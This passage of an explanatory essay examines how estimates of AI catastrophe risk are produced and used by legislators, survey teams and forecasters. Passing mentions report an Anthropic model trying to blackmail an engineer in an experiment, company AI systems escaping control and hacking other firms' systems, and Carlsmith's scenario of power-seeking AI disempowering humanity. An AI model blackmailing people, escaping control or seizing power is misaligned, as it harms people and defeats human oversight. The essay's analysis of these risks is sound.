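Averaging the column would be a mistake even if every entry had the same definition. Thirteen of the 39 people are listed at 50 percent or higher, but Nolan reports that the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome. People usually get into the table because someone asked them for a number and an editor noticed the answer. This favours people who are famous or have striking views, and it leaves out people who refuse to give a number.

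The book companion *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* presents its collected p(doom) numbers as experts throughout the field reporting a genuine emergency. It doesn't claim that the numbers are close to reality, and it criticizes the way people trade them at parties like details from a science fiction story. This more modest reading doesn't depend on the small difference between 10 and 20 percent, so it holds despite many of the mismatched definitions. But it doesn't fit every entry in a list like the encyclopaedia's, which gives only "more than 0 percent" for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

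## How have legislators and officials used the figures?

In a newspaper interview from early 2024, which Today in the Markets reposted, Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. He thought that "would be a reasonable number".

That remark bears on whether he later became more worried. At a steady yearly risk, 10 percent over 20 years grows over 30 years to

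1 − 0.9^1.5 = 0.146

or about 15 percent. This is the middle of the 10 to 20 percent that newspapers reported in December 2024 as his estimate for the next 30 years. His opinion may not have changed at all between the two interviews.

The table lists six occasions in 2026 when a legislator cited a percentage for the risk. These are a sample from two debates in the UK's House of Lords and the statements of US Senator Bernie Sanders. Other legislators have used the figures, including Ted Cruz, who got his from Musk.

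| Speaker, date and setting | Figure and its source | Event and horizon | Caveat | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax, 8 January, House of Lords | 10 to 25 percent, from Amodei | AI destroys humanity; no horizon | None | Support for a ban on superintelligence |
| Lord Strasburger, 29 January, House of Lords | "At least a 10% chance" and "5% to 20%", from surveys and reviews | An outcome as bad as extinction; existential catastrophe; no horizon | None | Support for a moratorium |
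| Lord Markham, 29 January, House of Lords | "10% or so", from unnamed experts | Unspecified "risks"; no horizon | "Or so" | Accepted the risk but opposed a one-sided moratorium |
| Sanders, 29 April, panel at the Capitol | 10 to 20 percent, from Hinton | AI wipes out humanity; no horizon | None | Question to experts |
| Sanders, around the same time, on X | 10 to 20 percent, from Hinton | AI wipes out humanity; no horizon reported | None reported | General warning, while he promoted a bill on data centres |
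| Sanders, 2 December, Senate floor | 10 to 20 percent, from Hinton | Human extinction; a few decades | The experts' fears may be misplaced | Support for a pause and a ban |

### The same 10 percent on both sides

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, he said Anthropic's chief executive had "assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%". He wanted ministers to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to seek an international ban.

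The range matches the one Amodei gave on Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023, but Fairfax applied it to a worse outcome. Amodei was describing a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which most people might survive. Fairfax also did not use Amodei's more recent answer of 25 percent, which he had given on stage four months before the debate without repeating the lower end of the range.

Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support in preparing the speech. Hansard doesn't show whether ControlAI supplied the percentage, but the figure could plausibly have reached Parliament from a podcast through a campaign briefing. Members also had little time to define terms. The advisory limit in the second debate was four minutes a speech.

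Another of Amodei's percentages appeared in both debates, but without its caveat in the second. On 8 January, Lord Goldsmith quoted him as saying that "maybe" we understand 3 percent of how AI systems work. Three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%".

In the second debate, on an international moratorium on superintelligence, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding regulation "our only hope" (Hansard, 2026). In support he cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Nolan, however, reports that the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave 5 percent. If both meant the same question in the same survey, at least half of the researchers gave 5 percent or less, so a majority can't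 have given 10 percent or more. Strasburger may have had a differently worded question in mind.

He added that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry, so his argument didn't depend on the exact figure. He quoted Hinton only for the joke that "It's a good time to be 76".

Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that serious people talk about risks of "10% or so" and called this "pretty significant". But he opposed a moratorium that only some countries would observe. He expected whoever builds superintelligence first to win everything, and he was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than of the West doing so. He preferred heavy spending on monitoring and on research into kill switches, which Western countries could then offer to everyone.

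A 10 percent risk can support either side of the moratorium debate, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if Western companies build superintelligence first and 30 percent if a rogue state does. Suppose also that the Western companies are certain to build it first without a moratorium. With a moratorium, let *s* be the chance that a rogue state builds it instead. The risk is then 0.3*s*, which is lower than 10 percent only if *s* is less than a third. Strasburger and Markham could agree on both risk estimates and still disagree about the moratorium, because they disagree about *s*.

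Members disagreed on how easily a rogue state could evade a ban. Markham thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. In the first debate, Goldsmith had pointed out that the most advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers make with a scarce supply of lithography machines and install in massive data centres. Governments could monitor all of these. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would probably stand in the way.

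Members and ministers made 24 speeches in the two debates, and only three included a percentage for the risk. Several speakers instead quoted the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. That statement contains no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Others mentioned the experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer.

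Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the second debate, quoted Amodei's claim in his new essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Nobody quoted Amodei's more hopeful judgement in the same essay that "our odds are good" if people act carefully.

### Sanders asks whether Hinton exaggerates

In early 2026, Sanders described the risk without giving a percentage. On 25 February he told the Senate that many experts, including Hinton, had told him there was "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI" (Congressional Record, 2026). He did give percentages for jobs, citing a report he had released to say that over the next decade automation could replace 47 percent of truck drivers, 64 percent of accountants and 89 percent of fast food workers. He used both the warning and the job figures to argue for a moratorium on new data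 centres.

Two months later, on 29 April, Sanders held a panel discussion at the Capitol with two researchers from North American universities and two from Beijing. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he asked whether people like Hinton are "exaggerating" when they put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He also asked whether Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, was exaggerating in speaking of "existential risks".

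Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that all four panelists agreed such warnings were not overstated. Their agreement is little evidence for any particular percentage. Someone who puts the risk at either 15 or 90 percent could say that Hinton isn't exaggerating. Even someone at 5 percent might say so, out of respect for a colleague or because the question also covered Yao's warning, which included no percentage.

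The replies matched the question only loosely. Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, began with "Well, I should agree" but never mentioned a probability. He said that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, then discussed the dangers of misunderstanding present-day AI. When Sanders asked if he had a real concern that AI could escape human control "with calamitous impacts", Zeng confirmed that he did.

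Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the risk of civilisation collapsing if AI development went unregulated was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". Some people could survive such a collapse. Hinton could accept Tegmark's figure without changing his own if he expected governments to regulate AI or survivors to rebuild.

Sanders also chose the panel. Zeng mentioned that he, Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence. Their agreement shows that respected researchers share Hinton's worry, which Sanders's audience may not have known, but not how common that worry is among researchers.

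A year earlier, Cruz had asked Musk how real the prospect of annihilation was and let him give the odds. Sanders instead stated the odds himself and asked for a reaction, as Nicholas Thompson and Victoria Derbyshire did when they interviewed Hinton.

Around the time of the panel, Sanders cited the same 10 to 20 percent in a long statement on X, according to Kashmir Reader. Judging by Pekingnology's account, the panel's critics cared more about the Chinese guests than about the risk figure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

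### The briefing of 16 September

Hubinger's figure of "more than 10 percent" alarmed the public in September 2026 and helped prompt calls for congressional hearings. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, called for hearings and that Sanders promised legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Neither man repeated the figure in the remarks Common Dreams quoted. Sanders emphasized the source of the warning, saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

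Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported on 9 September that Sanders would also hold a bipartisan briefing for his colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) said the session would be private and last an hour.

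Before the meeting, a preview in Common Dreams said Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI could cause human extinction within three decades. Reports of the briefing don't mention a percentage. The senators met behind closed doors, so outsiders can't check whether Hinton gave one, or whether he told them it was a gut feeling.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton told journalists after the briefing that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo places a similar warning inside the briefing, and he may well have given it twice. Hinton meant that the opportunity to regulate AI could pass within a year. He was not forecasting extinction in that time, and any disaster could come much later.

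He told *The Atlantic* the following week that one argument had resonated with the senators, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that checks the safety of medicines. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators who would test AI models. He also compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

This is only Hinton's account of what persuaded his audience, but the comparison might work better than a percentage. A drug company has to show evidence that its product is safe before selling it, and critics don't have to calculate the probability that an untested drug will kill people. A senator can therefore support the same approach to AI without deciding whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

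### Officials' own estimates

Officials can also give their own estimates instead of quoting a scientist's. People who compile p(doom) estimates attribute a 2023 figure of 15 percent to Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. The number alone doesn't show which outcome she meant or over what period.

British ministers declined to put a number on the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December, Baroness Lloyd of Effra described "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and said that people must take the possibility seriously. Lord Leong, replying to Fairfax in January, neither accepted nor disputed the 10 to 25 percent figure and said the government could not be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. Lloyd repeated his sentence almost word for word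 in the second debate three weeks later, so it was probably an agreed government line.

Both ministers gave figures on other subjects, including the more than 30 models the AI Security Institute had tested, the up to £15 million the government was providing for research on keeping AI under control, and the around £500 million it was providing to support British AI companies. A minister who accepted a 10 percent risk of extinction would have had to explain why the government was providing so much less for control research than for supporting companies. That may be one reason they avoided giving a percentage, though uncertainty about the risk is enough to explain it.

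President Trump rejected the danger altogether. On 14 September 2026, two days before the senators' briefing, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network. Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* quotes him dismissing the idea that AI will "take over, consume, and destroy the World" as a hoax. He compared it to warnings about climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia, and said the only guardrail people needed was a strong and smart president.

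The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. According to Segye Ilbo, he told the audience that neither robots nor AI would take over the world and that it was "all a scam". He suggested that the push to slow AI was politically motivated or a Chinese scheme.

Trump didn't mention Hinton's figure or anyone else's in these remarks, and the claim he denied is stronger than Hinton's. Someone who gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction thinks AI probably won't destroy the world. Trump went further and ruled out a takeover, which puts its probability at or near zero, and he has published no more of a method for that estimate than Hinton has for his. His comparisons with climate change and Russia were about the motives of people who give warnings, which would not settle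 how AI will behave even if he were right about them.

Sanders gave his own view on 15 September without using a percentage. When CBS News asked whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons, he said its potential danger was "probably greater". "Probably" describes his confidence in the comparison. He could believe that AI might do more damage than a nuclear war and still think such a disaster unlikely.

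### In the speech but not in the bill

The clearest use of a spoken figure to support a specific measure came on 2 December 2026, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

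According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders told senators not to take his own opinion, because he was not an expert but did listen to the experts. He then cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI drives people extinct within a few decades.

Sanders did not mention that Hinton's own estimate had been above 50 percent, or that Hinton had called the public range a wild guess. He also used the older time horizon, although Hinton had agreed on Newsnight in September that a 10 percent chance within a decade was not unreasonable.

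Sanders also said in the speech that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities, that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that voters in 46 of 47 communities had backed limits on data centres. Pollsters and election officials got those three figures by counting answers and votes. In a speech, the 10 to 20 percent figure sounds like the same kind of measurement, but it isn't based on any count.

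Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes Sanders as telling the Senate that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and that AI might turn out well, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry". He did not mention that Hinton himself had so little confidence in the number.

Sanders's post on X that day described the risk in words instead of giving the range. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reproduces the post, which claims that the creators of AI say it has "a significant chance of eliminating our species". This wording avoids the false precision of a percentage but attributes the view to AI's creators as a group, although one of them, Yann LeCun, puts the risk below 0.01 percent.

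Sanders gave the Senate several other warnings without percentages. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* lists Hubinger's statement that "AI could kill all humans" among them, but not his figure of more than 10 percent. Sanders also quoted Musk's opinion that people are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years. Musk said this while predicting an age of abundance, so he meant it less as a warning than it sounded in the speech.

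The bill Sanders was promoting doesn't depend on any of these estimates. He and Casar had announced it on 3 September, before Hubinger's post made "more than 10 percent" famous. Their announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives no probability of catastrophe. Sanders and Casar instead cited acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also accused the three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop or delay work if the technology outpaced their safeguards.

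In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define the AI it would prohibit by its capabilities. The ban would cover AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. A new federal agency would watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

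These provisions would not have to change if Hinton's estimate were 1 percent or 60 percent. A court or an inspector could try to establish what a system can do, but could not establish that it has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. The phrase "a broad range" still leaves much room for dispute about a system's capabilities.

The bill would also ban more than the speeches suggest. It would cover a system that only matched human ability across a broad range of tasks, while Hinton's argument is about AI that is more intelligent than people. Someone who accepted his percentage would therefore still need another reason to ban everything the bill covers.

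A probability would be more useful in an impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of a proposed law. The summary of the Sanders bill includes no such comparison. Britain did not yet have a bill to assess. Clement-Jones complained in January that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced no consultation or draft legislation.

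## How do the spoken figures compare with estimates made by a stated method?

Most legislators who used a percentage took it from one well-known person, so their argument depended on whom they chose. Lord Fairfax quoted Amodei's 10 to 25 percent in the House of Lords to support a ban on superintelligence. He could instead have quoted Yann LeCun, who put the risk below 0.01 percent, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom lists of p(doom) values usually place above 95 percent.

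### From LeCun to Yudkowsky

A list of figures makes both men's views look more numerical than they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives LeCun's probability of an existential catastrophe as "effectively zero". But TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Anyone who counted permanent control of the world's information as doom might get a much higher figure from LeCun's own opinions.

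Yudkowsky "rejects a polite percentage", according to International Business Times Australia. He is nearly certain that everyone would die, but only if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who is 95 percent sure of that, and who gives governments a one-in-three chance of stopping the companies first, would put the overall risk at about 63 percent.

Yoshua Bengio's estimate falls between the spoken figures and those made by a stated method. In 2023, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he said he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He based this partly on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade. If he meant a catastrophe within that decade that only human-level AI could cause, his figures imply a 40 percent risk (0.2/0.5) once such AI exists.

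More people inside the companies gave figures after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

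These interviews can't show what most of the speakers' colleagues think. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and mainly people with something to say agreed to talk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey team can avoid choosing whom to quote by inviting everyone who meets a fixed rule. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the October 2023 round, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Nearly all answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the wording of each question and the average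 answers.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

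The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents at or below it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. So a journalist could accurately report either the median of 5 percent or the mean of 16 percent as the average view.

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of that outcome through loss of control can't be higher than its probability by any route. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. The question's wording may have brought a vivid danger to mind, or some people may have read it as telling them to assume that humans lose control.

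The difference in wording probably also explains Lord Strasburger's claim that a majority of researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least 10 percent. That year, the median answer to the question about losing control, which 162 people answered, was 10 percent, while the median for the general question was 5 percent.

All participants also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. They had to assume that such AI will exist. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was only 9 percent, well below the means in the table, although Thomas Dietterich thought the assumption would produce alarming results. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably led people to give lower figures. Even among the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely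 bad outcomes at least 5 percent.

The wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform humans at every task. Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 50 percent, and the answers came to 17 years. They asked others for the probability by fixed dates, and those answers implied 34 years. Readers can find such inconsistencies because the questions and results were published, but they can't check whether Hinton's gut feeling contains inconsistencies just as large.

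### Who answers, and what do they know?

About 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had often ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes bias from differences such as seniority less likely but can't rule out a difference in worry. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent on the general question would fall from 47 to about 7 percent.

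Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard whose audience was asked a nearly identical question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. Small changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who go to a talk on existential risk are more likely to be worried about it.

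The respondents' expertise also has limits. Grace and colleagues call them "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Someone who has never considered the sub-goal argument may give a low figure for that reason, though someone who has studied it for years may have taken it up because they were already worried.

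AI Impacts sent out its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A minority with very high estimates had always raised the mean, so most of the change was probably among researchers with low or moderate estimates.

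Researchers' answers varied widely around the new median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of 2026. The survey team thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the team drew its list from.

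The survey's result, like the spoken figures, became narrower as people repeated it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

### A tournament that changed few minds

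Ezra Karger and colleagues tried to improve on a one-off survey by having people argue. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022, brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that have since been resolved. Participants forecast alone at first, then discussed their reasons in teams and could revise their numbers. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

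| Group | Median | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

Months of discussion did not bring the groups into agreement. The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were sceptical about the danger and eleven who were worried, and the two sides still disagreed widely. One reason may be that nothing could happen during the discussions to settle a question about 2100, whereas a disagreement about next month's inflation is soon resolved by the actual figure.

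All the groups estimated the probability of the same event over the same period, using the same procedure, yet the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong, so a careful method does not guarantee accuracy. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events 80 years away. The AI experts know the technology better, but some may have entered the field because they already feared it.

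Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* that such tournaments seemed trustworthy and that he found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far below his. He asked whether bad incentives might explain the results. It is hard to reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, because they would not be alive to collect a prize.

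The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. They are still useful for checking the claim that experts give 10 to 20 percent, because even the experts on existential risk, the most worried group, had a median below 5 percent for extinction this century.

### Six steps to 5 percent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave his own probability for each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates several of these steps in plainer terms.

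1. People can build, at an affordable cost, very capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems do seek power and cause enormous damage (65 percent).
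5. They take enough power to disempower all of humanity permanently (40 percent).
6. That is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the steps gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit the steps exactly. He called the numbers "subjective, unstable". In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

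Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith's estimate can identify which steps they dispute. LeCun thinks developers would have to design bad intentions into AI, so he would presumably put the third step far below 40 percent. Hinton, who expects almost any capable agent to learn to seek control, would put it higher. If the third and fifth steps each rise from 40 to 60 percent, the total rises from 5 to about 12 percent. If people are certain to build such AI, the first two steps become 100 percent and the original total rises to about 10 percent.

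The inputs are still one person's probability judgments, and the number of steps can affect the result. A cautious person who never puts any step above 80 percent can get at most 26 percent from six steps and 11 percent from ten. To correct for this, the person can also estimate the total directly and look for the source of any conflict between the two results. Hinton, Musk and Amodei have already given totals, so they could estimate the steps and compare.

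### What newer panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The panel answered for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

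| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even if progress is rapid, the typical expert on the panel puts the risk at 10 percent only by 2100. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction within 30 years is high by comparison. But the event the panel forecast requires about 800 million deaths. It therefore excludes a takeover in which AI rules people without killing them, which Hinton's figure on CBS included.

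Some panel members gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into acting before so many people died. They were assuming the kind of alarm that Sundar Pichai hopes for, so their low forecasts don't show that precautions are unnecessary.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025, seems to give a far more alarming result than the 2026 panel, but an expert could easily agree with both. Its experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

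People disagree even when the question defines the outcome and the deadline. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some thought people knew far too little to estimate it.

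### Ten percent by when?

One way to compare figures with different horizons is to ask what yearly chance, if it never changed, would add up to each. For a probability *P* over *n* years, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The speakers did not make this calculation themselves.

| Figure | Where something like it occurs | Yearly chance | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in 30 years | Bottom of Hinton's range in December 2024 | 0.35% | 3.5% |
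| 20 percent in 20 years | Hinton in Geneva | 1.1% | 11% |
| 10 percent in 10 years | Hinton on Newsnight | 1.05% | 10% |
| 20 percent in 5 years | Most alarming reading of Musk's answer to Cruz | 4.4% | 36% |

A headline could give all four as "10 to 20 percent", but the highest yearly chance is about twelve times the lowest. A 20 percent chance over 20 years and a 10 percent chance over 10 years have almost the same yearly rate, although the first sounds twice as high.

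A constant yearly chance suits dangers such as asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one year as in the next, but is a poor fit for the arrival of superintelligence. Superintelligence can't kill people before it is built. The danger may then be high for a few years, and it may nearly disappear if people come through that period with reliable control over the machines.

Suppose superintelligence brings a 20 percent chance of catastrophe soon after it arrives and no risk later. If it has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 10 years and a 90 percent chance of arriving within 30, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent over 10 years and 18 percent over 30, and it can never exceed 20 percent. A constant yearly risk that also gives 10 percent over the first decade would reach 27 percent after 30 years and keep rising towards 100 percent.

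Spreading a 30-year risk evenly can also overstate the risk in the first decade. If superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of arriving in the first decade but still a 90 percent chance within 30 years, the ten-year risk is 1 percent. Spreading the 30-year risk of 18 percent evenly would give about 6 percent for that decade. The horizon table is therefore useful for noticing that two figures conflict, but not for converting one person's forecast to another period.

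The 2026 panel's median forecasts imply that, if AI progress is rapid, the risk is about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. This scenario assumed that AI could match the best humans by 2030, yet the experts placed nine-tenths of the century's risk after that year. Each median comes from a separate set of answers, so there may be no single expert who held this view. The medians still suggest that many of the experts expect the danger to last for decades after AI catches up with people.

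### When a guess agrees with a survey

The survey means of 16.2 percent in 2023 and 18.3 percent in 2024 fall within Hinton's and Musk's range of 10 to 20 percent, but the 2023 median of 5 percent was half the bottom of that range. A writer can therefore present Hinton as typical by citing the mean, or as unusually worried by citing the median.

The surveyed researchers may also have moved their answers towards Hinton's view, which would explain part of the agreement. His warnings were in the news for months before the October 2023 survey, and he had given 10 to 20 percent at METR before the 2024 survey.

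Researchers were already worried in 2022, before Hinton spoke out, so the publicity of 2023 didn't create the worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 15.7 percent for the general question in the 2022 survey, almost the same as in 2023. The share of researchers giving at least 10 percent to extremely bad long-run effects fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so a change of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

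It may have contributed to the later rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent. Researchers had also seen much better models by then, and the averages don't show how much each factor contributed. Researchers' opinions could also have influenced the spoken figures. Hinton's public figure already allowed for the opinions of other AI researchers. If he had simply adopted their average, a survey of researchers would match his figure even if they were all wrong.

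An experiment with chatbots shows how little agreement can mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the survey's general question. The models had learned from much of the same text, which probably included news stories about Hinton and about the survey itself. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, an invented but plausible value, the average of all 241 is worth

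241/(1 + 240 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent estimates. AI researchers are less alike than that, but they also read the same papers and news. A survey team could measure how much a famous figure affects them by mentioning Hinton's 10 to 20 percent to a random half of the respondents before asking for their own.

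## Are the figures unscientific, and how have the speakers replied?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects Hinton's figure outright. When Ezra Klein asked him about it in a podcast interview that The New York Times released on 23 September 2026, Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science" or on research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

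Huang also called such predictions "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college by making them think AI will leave them no jobs. He said the track record of AI "doomers" was "literally horrible". Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that his example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists.

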